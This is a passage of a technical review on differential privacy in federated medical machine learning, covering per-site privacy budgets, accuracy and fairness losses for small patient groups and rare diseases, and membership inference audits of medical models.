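When each hospital draws batches from its own patients, a hospital with few patients uses each of them more often, so the same noise protects them less. Rahman and colleagues measured this effect in a 2013–2014 survey of men who have sex with men in 13 cities, treating each city as a site. Each participant contributed one record, so the privacy guarantee covered all of a person's data in the survey. The smallest site, Bucharest, had 59 people in the training data and used, on average, half of them in each training step.

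The researchers chose four noise levels that a conventional rule associates with ε between 1 and 8. When they calculated the total privacy loss for each city, ε for the least-protected city ranged from 22.1 to 224.1, more than 20 times the nominal figure at every noise level, mainly because the sites had few people. With a noise multiplier of σ = 0.8, ε was 92.9 for a site with 59 people and would have been 20.4 with 1,000 people and 5.2 with 10,000. A small hospital that copies its noise multiplier from a study with large sites may therefore give its patients hardly any protection.

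The ε of 2.90 in the lung-cancer study may have the same problem. Adnan and colleagues report 705 training slides and a batch size of 32. Each hospital trained its own copy of the model, but the published value is close to the ε of about 2.6 that Bu and colleagues' approximation gives if all the slides formed one pool. If each hospital drew batches of 32 from its own slides, the smallest, with about 159 training slides, used each slide more than four times as often per step as in the pooled case. The approximation then gives an ε of about 6 for that hospital.

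The other runs in the paper also raise doubts about its privacy budgets. When the clipping norm doubled and the listed noise stayed at 4, the reported ε rose from 2.90 to 3.89. If 4 is the noise multiplier, ε should not have changed. If 4 is the absolute standard deviation, the multiplier fell to 2, and the paper elsewhere reports an ε of 10.0 for that multiplier. Neither reading explains the 3.89 unless other settings also changed.

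Hoang's study used far larger privacy budgets. It combined whole hospitals into two, three or four groups, keeping each hospital's data together, whereas most simulations shuffle patients between artificial sites. It compared fixed noise with noise that shrinks during training. With two groups and fixed noise, accuracy was 55.2% at ε = 100 and 75.6% at ε = 2,000, compared with 50% for guessing. Shrinking noise gave 60.8% and 80.4% for the same starting values. But in that scheme ε applies to a single round and rises from one round to the next up to a set maximum, so the two methods did not provide equal privacy. Even an ε of 100 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, and training lasted 100 rounds.

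It is also unclear what the ε of 6 in the blood-cell study protects. Haj Fares and Saad describe clipping as a limit on individual data contributions, but their equations clip each hospital's whole update. If the guarantee covers one image, it protects only one blood cell, and a person's sample contains many. Noise lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points with ten simulated hospitals and 0.1 with twenty, but these figures do not show how much accuracy would be lost in protecting a patient.

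### Accuracy at stricter budgets

Rahman and colleagues also raised the noise until the least-protected city reached a chosen ε. They trained a network with 9,857 parameters on data that included 248 people with HIV, about 19 per city. They tested it on another 2,358 people, 249 of whom had HIV.

Each city added the full amount of noise separately, so the relevant signal-to-noise ratio is kμ/√(Md), with k = 248 and M = 13. The last column of the table gives this ratio, calculated from the study's settings.

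| ε of the least-protected city | AUROC | Highest possible signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping without noise | 0.651 | – |
| 22.1 | 0.629 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.553 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.524 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.523 | 0.2 |

The model lost most of its predictive power when the noise became about as large as the signal. At ε = 8, it was no longer distinguishable from models that each city trained alone without noise, which had an AUROC of 0.565, so training together no longer gave a detectable benefit.

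The private model was also unreliable. Over five training runs that differed only in their random numbers, it identified between 12% and 73% of infected people at ε = 8, and between 8% and 92% at ε = 4. This was partly because the researchers set the cut-off for a positive prediction using the noisy model's own outputs. A real federation would probably have the privacy budget for only one such run.

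A comparison with a simpler model does not support the formula. Under the formula, logistic regression with 52 parameters should tolerate noise better than the network, because its ratio should be about 14 times as high. But at ε = 22.1, noise lowered the regression's AUROC from 0.672 to 0.631, a larger drop than the network's. This is weak evidence against the formula, because the regression's results varied by 0.024 between runs.

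Poor tuning can be mistaken for an effect of differential privacy. In an earlier version of the study, the private network did little better than chance, and the researchers attributed this to the small cohorts. They later found that the learning rate was 40 times too low, so clipped gradients barely moved the model from its starting point. Correcting it raised the AUROC from 0.534 to 0.650 with σ = 0.8. The large performance loss at ε = 8 remained, but the researchers had chosen the new learning rate at a much lower noise level, and one chosen for ε = 8 might do somewhat better.

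The study does not show whether noise harmed some cities more than others, because the test data included only 4 to 35 infected people per city and the city-by-city comparison used a model with ε = 92.9, a level at which noise had no measurable effect even overall. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) found that as ε shrank, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell more for people without hypertension than for people with it.

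### The nearest evidence on rare diseases

A limited search found no federated study that trained a model with differential privacy and reported its accuracy for each rare disease. *Adaptive Federated Few-Shot Rare-Disease Diagnosis with Energy-Aware Secure Aggregation* (2025) comes closest in aim. It proposes a framework that combines differential privacy and secure aggregation with few-shot learning, a set of methods for learning a new category from a handful of examples.

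Most published results from rare-disease federations measure the effect of collaboration rather than the effect of differential privacy noise. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* attributes its model's better performance on outside data to the larger and more varied set of images that two sites could provide. Fewer than half of rare-disease patients get a molecular diagnosis after whole-genome sequencing, and *Federated learning for the pathogenicity annotation of genetic variants* addresses one step in that diagnosis, deciding whether a change in a patient's DNA (a variant) causes disease. Its federated models generally did as well as centrally trained ones or better, and needed a smaller share of the data to work well on independent sets. If differential privacy were added, the unit of privacy would matter here too, because one patient can contribute many variants.

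Real hospital networks have used differential privacy, though for a simpler task than model training. *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* describes a system that answers statistical queries at three French centres (Toulouse, Reims and Foch). Researchers used it to compare the care of patients with metastatic lung cancer before and after the first wave of COVID-19. Such queries need much less noise than training a diagnostic model does.

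The HIV study is the best available guide on cohort size. Its results may be too pessimistic for syndromes with distinctive features, because the questionnaires predicted infection poorly even without differential privacy. The best conventional model, trained on pooled data, had an AUROC of 0.696. But the study's 248 infected participants would be a large cohort for most rare diseases.

### Comparisons that missing details rule out

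Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed medical studies published up to March 2025 and found that many state ε without δ or the accounting method. Among studies that used something other than DP-SGD, more than a third left out essential details such as the privacy budget or the accountant. Clipping norms, noise multipliers and the number of passes through the data are also often missing. The reviewers consider the problem especially serious in federated learning. Some papers are also unclear about where the privacy comes from. *Federated learning with differential privacy for breast cancer diagnosis* attributes it to hospitals not having to pool their data, which by itself provides no differential privacy.

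Among the federated studies in the review, the accuracy of Nguyen and colleagues' chest X-ray model fell from 99% to about 90% at ε = 0.3, and that of Mehmood and colleagues' brain-scan model fell from 88% to 78% at ε = 5.6. The reviewers could find no accounting method for either study, so these figures can't be used to tell which group of patients had better protection, or to conclude that chest X-rays tolerate much stronger privacy than brain scans.

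Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, provided every budget is calculated the same way. The review lists the accuracy of Gong and colleagues' federated model for intensive-care data as 88% without differential privacy, 78% at ε = 10 and 75% at ε = 2. For Riess and colleagues' brain-scan model, accuracy was 90.1% without differential privacy, 90% at ε = 10 and 81.6% at ε = 1. These results give some idea of how quickly accuracy falls as the budget shrinks, but they don't show whether one hospital's patients are better protected than another's.

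The review's summary of accuracy results has 29 entries, and 11 of them give only one privacy budget. Results at a single budget can be very misleading. In the HIV study, the AUROC was nearly constant from ε = 224 to ε = 47 and dropped steeply below that, so researchers who reported only ε = 47 could have concluded that privacy did not reduce accuracy. *FFT-GA-BC*, a study of federated genomics, tests eight budgets from 0.1 to 50, all with δ = 10⁻⁵. Its noise formula covers only a single release, however, so the total privacy loss also depends on how many noisy updates each site sends.

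A missing δ usually matters less than the other omissions. Noise with μ = 1 corresponds to ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and to about 3.1 at δ = 10⁻³. In one of Rahman and colleagues' calculations, which had 1,427 training participants, raising δ from one in a million to 1/1,427 lowered ε only from 98.7 to 81.1. By contrast, a different accounting method changed ε sevenfold in Abadi and colleagues' example, and the HIV study's nominal budgets were wrong by a factor of more than 20.

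Gaps like these also weaken general conclusions about which kinds of medical data tolerate noise. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the lung-cancer study as evidence that microscope slides are among the more vulnerable kinds, but that study's direct comparison found no loss of performance on slides from the participating hospitals. The apparent drop at ε = 10 is about the size that chance would produce.

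The review recommends that authors report ε, δ, the accountant, the dataset size and results at several privacy budgets, with a non-private model for comparison. A federation also needs to know the unit of privacy and the ε of its smallest site, which that list omits. The calculation of ε may not cover everything that depends on patients' data. Rahman and colleagues state that theirs excludes the choice of learning rate, the averages used to scale the questionnaire answers, the cut-off for a positive prediction, and the weights that depend on the number of infected people in each city. One person can noticeably change the weight for a city with only a few infected participants.

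## How privacy changes accuracy across diseases and patient groups

Several studies that trained on pooled data report how much accuracy each diagnosis or patient group loses, which most federated studies omit. The pooled-data studies added noise only once, so hospitals that each add the full amount should expect larger losses.

Two studies each trained a network with differential privacy on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and their results seem to conflict. One network lost about two points of AUROC, while the other performed no better than chance. Neither study included a disease with as few as 20 or 50 patients.

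### Eight findings on 153,502 chest X-rays

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients at the university hospital in Aachen, holding out 39,809 for testing. Radiologists had labelled the images for eight findings. The network was pretrained on 210,652 public chest X-rays before private training. Its average AUROC over the eight findings was 89.7% without differential privacy, 87.4% at ε = 7.89, 85.0% at ε = 1.06 and 83.1% at ε = 0.29. Three other network designs showed a similar trend, as did a network for detecting glaucoma in retinal photographs.

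Each guarantee covers one image, but the average patient has more than four. At ε = 7.89, μ is about 1.6 for one image and up to 6.5 for a patient with four, who gets hardly any protection. At ε = 1.06, the same patient has a μ of about 1.1, which Dong and colleagues would call borderline. Meaningful protection for such a patient therefore lowers AUROC by closer to five points than two.

*Private, fair and accurate* (2023), the preprint of the study, lists the results for each finding.

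| Finding | Training images | AUROC without privacy | AUROC at ε = 7.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71,732 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Pneumonic infiltrates, right lung | 17,666 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Collapsed lung tissue, right | 14,841 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Congestion | 13,096 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Pneumonic infiltrates, left lung | 12,431 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Fluid around the right lung | 12,334 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
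| Collapsed lung tissue, left | 11,916 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Fluid around the left lung | 9,969 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The unrounded accuracy losses range from 1.6 points for fluid around the right lung to 3.8 for congestion. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found almost no correlation between the loss and the number of images (r = 0.06). Accuracy tended to fall more for findings that the non-private model detected poorly (r = 0.44).

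With only eight findings, both correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7 for the correlation with class size and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation with difficulty. Seven of the findings have between 10,000 and 18,000 images, so the correlation with class size depends largely on the eighth, enlarged heart. Excluding congestion removes the trend with difficulty from the rounded figures.

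The paper also reports that AUROC itself correlates with class size, at 0.57 without privacy and 0.52 with it, and concludes that the models discriminate against under-represented diagnoses. The table contradicts this. The most common finding has the lowest AUROC without privacy, and the correlations recalculated from the rounded values are about −0.56 and −0.49, nearly as strong but negative.

### Did rare conditions lose the most?

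Mohammadi and colleagues write in their review that the losses in this study depended on difficulty, "with clinically complex or rare conditions affected most". The study does not support the claim about rare conditions, because it tested none. Its least common finding had almost 10,000 training images, and congestion, which had the largest loss, was the fourth most common of the eight findings.

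The review adds that some under-represented groups benefited from stronger privacy. This probably refers to patients under 30, who made up only 2.8% of the training images. Their lead in accuracy over other patients grew from 4.0 points without privacy to 7.1 at ε = 0.29. But their AUROC still fell, from 91.6% to 86.5%, and their lead grew only because other patients lost more.

| Age | Training images | AUROC without privacy | AUROC at ε = 0.29 | Loss in points |
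|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6% | 86.5% | 5.2 |
| 30–59 | 42,340 | 91.0% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| 60–69 | 36,882 | 89.7% | 83.0% | 6.7 |
| 70–79 | 48,864 | 88.7% | 81.7% | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2% | 81.3% | 6.9 |

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients cooperate better during the examination and have fewer other illnesses. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for men and women, 6.8 and 6.2 points respectively.

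Accuracy in a small age group is a poor guide to accuracy in a rare disease. The network can apply what it learns from 70-year-olds with pneumonia to a 25-year-old with pneumonia, so the relevant k is the number of patients of any age with the finding. For a rare syndrome, the network has no such larger group to learn from unless the syndrome resembles a common condition.

Even this study's least common finding, fluid around the left lung, can give a much stronger signal than a rare cohort. At ε = 7.89, the formula kμ/√d puts the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio at about 7 for that finding and 0.04 for a cohort of 50. At ε = 0.29, the ratio for the same finding falls to about 0.4, yet the average AUROC over all findings was still 83%. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for this network, which had already been trained on public chest X-rays, but the result does not show how well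 the network would do on a syndrome missing from the public images.

### Pancreatic cancer on 975 CT scans

The study's other dataset is closer in size to a rare-disease federation. It consists of abdominal CT scans of 1,625 patients at a Munich hospital, of whom 867 had pancreatic cancer (ductal adenocarcinoma) and 758 had no tumour. Each patient contributed one scan, so the privacy guarantee applies to each patient. The network trained on 975 of the scans, without pretraining.

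The CT model's AUROC fell from 99.7% to 99.3% at ε = 8, 95.6% at ε = 1.06 and 86.8% at ε = 0.29. Between the loosest and strictest budgets, it lost 12 points, while the X-ray model lost four. The CT model's larger loss is expected given its smaller dataset, though the lack of pretraining probably contributed too.

The stated privacy budgets may be too low. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues give the sampling rate as 0.31, which is the batch size of 512 divided by all 1,625 scans. If the batches came only from the 975 training scans, the rate was 0.53 and μ was about 1.7 times as high as they calculated.

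They also report that accuracy fell for some age groups under strict privacy budgets. The table divides the patients into four age groups, and its last column gives the difference in accuracy between each group and the other patients.

| Age group | Training patients | Test patients with / without tumour | AUROC without privacy | AUROC at ε = 0.29 | Accuracy difference at ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
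| Youngest | 231 | 23 / 63 | 100.0% | 87.9% | +9.0 |
| Second | 290 | 48 / 37 | 99.9% | 85.9% | +1.9 |
| Third | 228 | 54 / 25 | 98.5% | 84.4% | −9.5 |
| Oldest | 226 | 48 / 27 | 100.0% | 89.2% | −2.0 |

The mix of patients in each group could produce much of the difference in accuracy between groups. If the model recognised 70% of tumours and 90% of healthy patients in every age group, its accuracy would be 85% in the youngest group, where most patients are healthy, and 76% in the third group, where most have a tumour. According to the paper, young patients and men are over-represented among the controls and score better as a result.

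AUROC does not depend on this mix, and it varied much less between the groups. Over three training runs at ε = 0.29, its standard deviation was 9.1 points in the youngest group and 7.2 in the oldest, both more than the largest difference between groups. The overall loss at this budget is clear, but the evidence that it mainly affected particular age groups is weak.

### Hospital records, and a network that learned nothing

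*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) found much larger losses. The researchers used the first 24 hours of records from 21,877 stays in intensive care to predict whether a patient would die there or stay more than three days. They also trained a network to recognise 14 findings on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Task | Model | AUROC without privacy | AUROC with privacy | ε |
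|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Death in intensive care | Recurrent neural network | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Stay of more than three days | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Stay of more than three days | Recurrent neural network | 0.67 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Chest X-ray findings | Image network | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The two predictions from the records can be compared because they used the same patients, types of model and privacy budgets. About 7% of the patients died, while roughly half stayed more than three days. For logistic regression, privacy removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over chance in predicting deaths and about half in predicting long stays. This fits the idea that predictions of rarer outcomes lose more accuracy, but the two outcomes also differ in other ways, and even the rarer one included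 some 1,600 deaths.

Hernia, which appears in about 0.3% of the X-ray images (roughly 300), is closer to a rare disease. The network trained without differential privacy recognised it better than any other finding, with an AUROC of 0.98. With privacy, no finding exceeded 0.54. Hernia's distinctive appearance therefore did not prevent the loss of accuracy in this small class, but this is not evidence of disparate impact, because the network also stopped recognising the common findings.

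Suriyakumar and colleagues did not find the larger gaps between white and Black patients that they had expected under differential privacy. In the logistic regression predicting death, the AUROC gap went from 0.04 in favour of white patients to 0.02 in favour of Black patients. The gaps in sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive predictions all became zero. A model that predicts survival for everyone would also have zero gaps on these three measures, but it would miss every death.

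They therefore looked at influence, an estimate of how the error on a test patient would change if a given training patient were removed. When differential privacy was added, survivors replaced patients who died as the largest contributors to the predictions, and white patients replaced Black patients as the most helpful group for predictions about Black patients. The average influence of Black training patients on Black test patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12, but these figures are noisy, with standard deviations of 2.19 and 1.45. Differential privacy also limits every patient's influence by design, so a large group will tend to outweigh a small one even if the predictions remain good for both.

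### Why the two X-ray studies disagree

Neither dataset size nor a strict privacy budget can explain the disagreement. Both studies had more than 100,000 images. Suriyakumar and colleagues' network had an AUROC of only 0.51 even at ε = 174,000, which offers no real protection, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' network still reached 0.83 at ε = 0.29.

The noise was substantial even though ε was as high as 174,000. The noise multiplier σ was 0.1, the clipping norm 5 and the batch size 64, and a network of this design has about 7 million parameters. After clipping, the summed gradients of a batch could have a length of at most 320, while the noise had a length of about 1,320. ε was so high because small batches were combined with a low σ, which wastes privacy budget, as Sander and colleagues described.

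Suriyakumar and colleagues also divided each batch into 16 smaller batches of four images. If their software clipped each group of four together, as such software normally does, four patients combined could contribute no more than one patient can in standard DP-SGD, and the largest possible signal would fall from 320 to 80.

The studies also differed in their starting networks and training settings. Suriyakumar and colleagues started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs and took their settings from an earlier study that trained without privacy. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues started from a network pretrained on chest X-rays, switched off the random rotation and flipping of images, raised the learning rate tenfold for private training and ran about 180,000 steps. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time on the same images, so their separate effects are unknown. According to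 the paper, the recurrent network for hospital records used batch normalisation even in its private version, which undermines the clipping limit.

The failed X-ray network shows what can happen when developers add DP-SGD to an existing training procedure, not the smallest possible loss of accuracy from privacy. The Aachen result is closer to that minimum, but only for findings with thousands of examples.

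### Groups of 37 and 38 speakers

The smallest groups with separate results come from a study of speech recordings. In *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on recordings of 1,979 German speakers to recognise dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles), dysglossia (speech problems caused by changes to the mouth or throat), cleft lip and palate, and healthy speech. Differential privacy at ε = 7.51 lowered average accuracy from 99.1% to 95.3%. δ was 0.001, about twice 1/n, so the privacy guarantee is weaker than ε alone implies.

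The table sorts the groups of patients by size.

| Condition and age | Training speakers | Accuracy without privacy | At ε = 7.51 | At ε = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft lip and palate, 15–29 | 37 | 97.8% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Dysarthria, 30–49 | 38 | 99.5% | 92.9% | 72.7% |
| Dysglossia, 30–49 | 58 | 99.1% | 93.2% | 83.8% |
| Dysglossia, 70 and over | 78 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 80.5% |
| Dysarthria, 50–69 | 95 | 99.0% | 93.4% | 74.8% |
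| Dysarthria, 70 and over | 98 | 99.3% | 95.1% | 82.8% |
| Dysglossia, 50–69 | 237 | 98.5% | 92.4% | 75.0% |
| Cleft lip and palate, under 15 | 290 | 99.8% | 96.1% | 89.7% |

At ε = 7.51, smaller groups tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.74 between group size and accuracy loss. At ε = 0.87, the correlation was only −0.14. Among speakers with dysarthria, the strictest privacy budget reduced accuracy most for those under 70, both in the group of 38 speakers and in the group of 95.

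The 37 young people with a cleft lip and palate lost ten points at ε = 7.51, while the 290 children with the same condition lost fewer than four. Group size is only one possible reason. The young people had on average about two minutes of recordings each, compared with five for the children. Their speech was also closer to that of their healthy peers, which made the two harder for the network to tell apart. A speech recogniser correctly recognised 54% of their words and 65% of their healthy peers' words, compared with 46% and 63% for the children. However, the network could learn about the condition from all 327 speakers, an advantage that patients with a rare disease would not have.

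The size of a gap can also mislead. The children's lead over the young people was 2 points without privacy, 9 at ε = 7.51 and 3 at ε = 0.87. Stricter privacy narrowed the gap because the children lost accuracy, while the young people's results hardly changed.

A smaller dataset in the same study had only 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 without. Accuracy fell from 82% to 69% at ε = 7.42, though pretraining on public recordings of healthy speakers recovered most of the loss. Fifty patients with one syndrome among thousands of others would fare worse, because here the network only had to separate two groups of equal size.

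Other results give only overall accuracy. The review by Mohammadi and colleagues reports that the accuracy of Kaess and colleagues' chest CT model fell from 99.5% to 97.4% at ε = 8. The accuracy of Guo and colleagues' skin image model fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3. The reviewers could not find a privacy accounting method for either model, so these figures are not good evidence that privacy reduces accuracy more for skin images than for CT scans.

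### What each fairness measure hides

In their review, Mohammadi and colleagues list only five medical studies that examined fairness under differential privacy, and they do not include *Chasing Your Long Tails*. The studies use several measures and sometimes give different measures the same name. Statistical parity normally compares how often a model gives a positive result in two groups, and the review defines it this way, but both studies led by Tayebi Arasteh use the term for a difference in accuracy.

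| Measure | What it compares between groups | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC gap | How well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones | Errors at the cut-off that doctors actually use |
| Accuracy gap | The share of correct answers | Missed cases, if few patients in a group are sick |
| Statistical parity | The share of positive results | Whether those results are correct |
| Equal opportunity, or underdiagnosis | The share of sick patients the model finds or misses | False alarms |
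| Specificity gap | The share of healthy patients the model clears | Missed cases |

Statistical parity is a poor measure of fairness when a disease is more common in one group. In the Aachen test images, 29% of patients under 30 had an enlarged heart, compared with 54% of those aged 80 or over. A model that made no mistakes would therefore have a parity difference of 25 points, and closing the gap would require wrong diagnoses.

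Accuracy is even less suitable for a rare disease. If 20 of 10,000 test patients have a syndrome, a model that never predicts it is still 99.8% accurate.

AUROC avoids both problems but does not account for the cut-off. Noise can shift a model's scores for one group so that most of that group's patients fall below a shared cut-off, even if the model still ranks them correctly among themselves. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces differences between groups to this shared cut-off.

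For a rare disease, sensitivity is the most relevant measure because it is the proportion of patients with the disease whom the model identifies. Studies should report it with the false-positive rate, since a model can identify every patient by giving everyone a positive result. They should also report the sensitivity without differential privacy for the same patients.

The choice of patient groups can also hide a loss of accuracy. Most audits divide patients by age and sex. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), for example, compares men, women and three age bands, the youngest of which extends to 39. Even if a model failed on every patient with a rare syndrome, the results for such broad groups would barely change.

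### Measuring a loss with 20 test patients

Suppose the test data includes 20 patients with a rare disease and the model finds 16 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. The usual approximation for the margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.175,

or about 18 points in either direction. A more accurate method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives a range from 58% to 92%. The true sensitivity could thus be that of a fairly good test or little better than tossing a coin.

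Published comparisons often rest on groups of this size. The youngest group in the CT study had 23 test patients with a tumour. The speech study had 21 test speakers aged 15 to 29 with a cleft lip and palate. A 14-point difference in sensitivity between them and the children therefore corresponds to about three people. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their models one calendar year at a time, and in 2008 only about three of the 162 Black patients died.

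Comparing a private and an ordinary model on the same patients makes a loss of sensitivity easier to detect, because patients whom both models diagnose correctly, or both miss, drop out of the comparison. But a large loss can still go undetected in a small cohort. If the private model misses five patients whom the ordinary one found and gains none, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.06. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if the private model misses at least six. With 20 patients, sensitivity would therefore have to fall by 30 points, for example from 80% to 50%, before the test detected a loss.

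When a study compares many groups, some differences will look large by chance. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* tests published differences against chance and corrects for the number of comparisons. On this test, the differences by age and sex in the pancreatic cancer model trained without differential privacy could not be distinguished from chance. The noise added for differential privacy also makes results vary between training runs, so a single run cannot show how large that variation is. For the X-ray model, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the test images, which does not show how much the results would change if they retrained the model with new noise.

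To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five points, a federation needs about 246 test patients with the disease. For a disease that affects one person per million, that is more than half of all patients in the EU, and their data could not be used to train the model. Pooling 20 rare diseases with 20 test patients each would measure overall sensitivity to within four points, but would not show which diseases the model misses.

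Cross-validation makes more efficient use of scarce patient data. The federation divides the patients into five parts and trains five models, testing each on the part left out of its training. Each patient's data therefore tests one model and helps train the other four. If the federation shares all five models, each patient's μ doubles.

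## Which patients can be recognised as training members

Adding noise makes models less accurate for patients with rare conditions, but leaving it out may expose these patients more than others to membership inference. Attacks on medical models have identified some patients as training members with near certainty, even where the average patient seemed safe. The patients identified this way tend to be unusual in some respect, though not always because their disease is rare.

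### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership inference attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model is very confident about it. This works badly because many records are so easy that a model gets them right whether or not it has trained on them. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image network to 92% accuracy on half of a dataset and looked at the 1% of images on which it had the lowest error. Only 48% of those images were in the training half.

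Their likelihood-ratio attack instead compares the model's confidence with the confidence one would expect for that particular record. It has four steps.

1. The attacker trains many comparison models on random samples of similar data, so that half of the models train on the record in question and half do not.
2. For each model, the attacker notes the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a normal distribution.
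3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the models trained with the record, with mean m_in and standard deviation s_in, and another to the models trained without it, with m_out and s_out.
4. The attacker looks up the target model's value for the record in both distributions and divides the first density by the second. A high ratio points to membership.

Suppose that models trained on a patient's X-ray give it an average value of 4 and models trained without it give an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 97%, that value is about 20 times as likely if the model was trained on the X-ray as if it was not. For a more typical patient, the averages might be 4 and 3.8. The same value would then give a ratio of 0.9, which is hardly evidence either way.

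The two distributions also give a measure of each record's exposure. If both are normal, the attack's AUROC for the record is

Φ((m_in − m_out) / √(s_in² + s_out²)).

This is 0.98 for the first patient and 0.56 for the second. The gap between the averages is close to Feldman's definition of memorisation.

Carlini and colleagues used 256 comparison models for most datasets. Training them for the smaller image sets takes roughly 26 hours on one machine, at about six minutes per model, and the same models can test every record in the attacker's collection. A version of the attack that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record. In their tests, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

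### Why averages hide the exposed patients

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that try to tell whether a person was in the training data. The first is always right for a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. Only the first threatens anyone's privacy, although both have the same average accuracy.

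Real attacks differ in the same way. The table shows three of those run against networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Low error means member | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Confident guesses for outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Of the three attacks, the one on outliers has the lowest average accuracy, but it identifies training members that the first attack misses. The recommendation is therefore to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

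In a rare-disease federation, the average accuracy of an attack is even less informative. If 20 of 10,000 training patients share a syndrome, and an attack identifies all 20 with certainty but guesses for the others, its average accuracy is 50.1%. An auditor who saw only this figure would judge the model safe.

### The audit of seven medical datasets

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026), Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to each patient by attacking models trained on seven established medical datasets, which included images, electrocardiograms and health records. One dataset had 21,799 electrocardiograms and another had 377,110 chest radiographs, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. TUM reports that the attacks failed for much of the data but linked some patients to the models with almost 100%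 certainty.

Patients from underrepresented groups were significantly easier to identify. Ntumba writes in Imperial College London's announcement that these groups included ones defined by demographics, disease or how their data was collected. Moritz Knolle told Physics World that patients from underrepresented minorities tended to be over-represented in the top 1% of risk.

A group can be over-represented in the top 1% without most of its members being exposed. Suppose a group makes up 100 of 10,000 patients and 10 of the 100 patients at highest risk. The group is ten times over-represented, but 90 of its members are not among those at highest risk. Askari and Golnari (2026), citing the *Nature* audit in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, also note that group size explains part of the over-representation. This is a concern for rare-disease cohorts, which are small by definition.

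The number of patients at high risk also grew as the models became larger and more complex, though other factors matter too. In a follow-up, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models of each of three types on emergency-department records, each model on a random half of the patients. For every record, they tested whether predictions differed between the models trained with and without that patient.

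| Model type | Training records with a significant change | Later records of the same patients with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93.5% | 2.25% |
| Neural network | 3.6% | 0.12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.8% | 0.04% |

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, are a traditional method that hospitals widely use for tabular data. Here they made far more patients recognisable as training members than a modern neural network did.

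These percentages overstate what an attacker could do, because the test compares 100 models with 100 others, while an attacker has only one target model. If the mean predictions of the two groups differ by half a standard deviation, a t-test with 100 models in each group gives a p-value of about 0.0005, but an attacker's AUROC for the same record would be only 0.64.

The last column matters because an attacker may not have the record that a hospital used for training. Training on a patient's data can sometimes also change the model's prediction for a later scan or blood test from the same patient, and that later record can be enough for an attacker. In a large collection of electrocardiograms, Knolle and colleagues found significant changes on some recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. Most changes on later records were small, but a few exceeded 70 percentage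 points.

Such traces can harm patients even if nobody attacks the model. In a simulated deployment, when patients returned with a condition that their earlier records did not show, models that had trained on those records missed it more often than models that had not. The increase in missed diagnoses was modest, but a patient who contributed healthy scans before developing a rare disease would be in this position.

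### Similar accuracy, very different exposure

Askari and Golnari found large differences in exposure between models that were about equally accurate, so the growth in risk with model size may not simply result from larger models often being more accurate. They used three existing encoders, which are networks that turn chest X-rays into lists of numbers, and left them unchanged. They then trained a small model, or head, on top of each encoder to recognise the findings in the X-rays.

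One type of head was linear, and the other had a hidden layer of 512 units. With the radiology encoder, the linear head had about 11,000 parameters and the other about 400,000. For each combination of encoder and head type, 200 heads were trained, each on a random half of 10,500 patients from CheXpert, a public X-ray collection. A patient's exposure was the attack's highest AUROC on any of that patient's images.

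| Encoder | Head | AUROC for diagnosis | Attack AUROC over all records | Patients with exposure of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP (biomedical images and text) | Linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | Larger | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| DINOv2 (general images) | Linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.6% |
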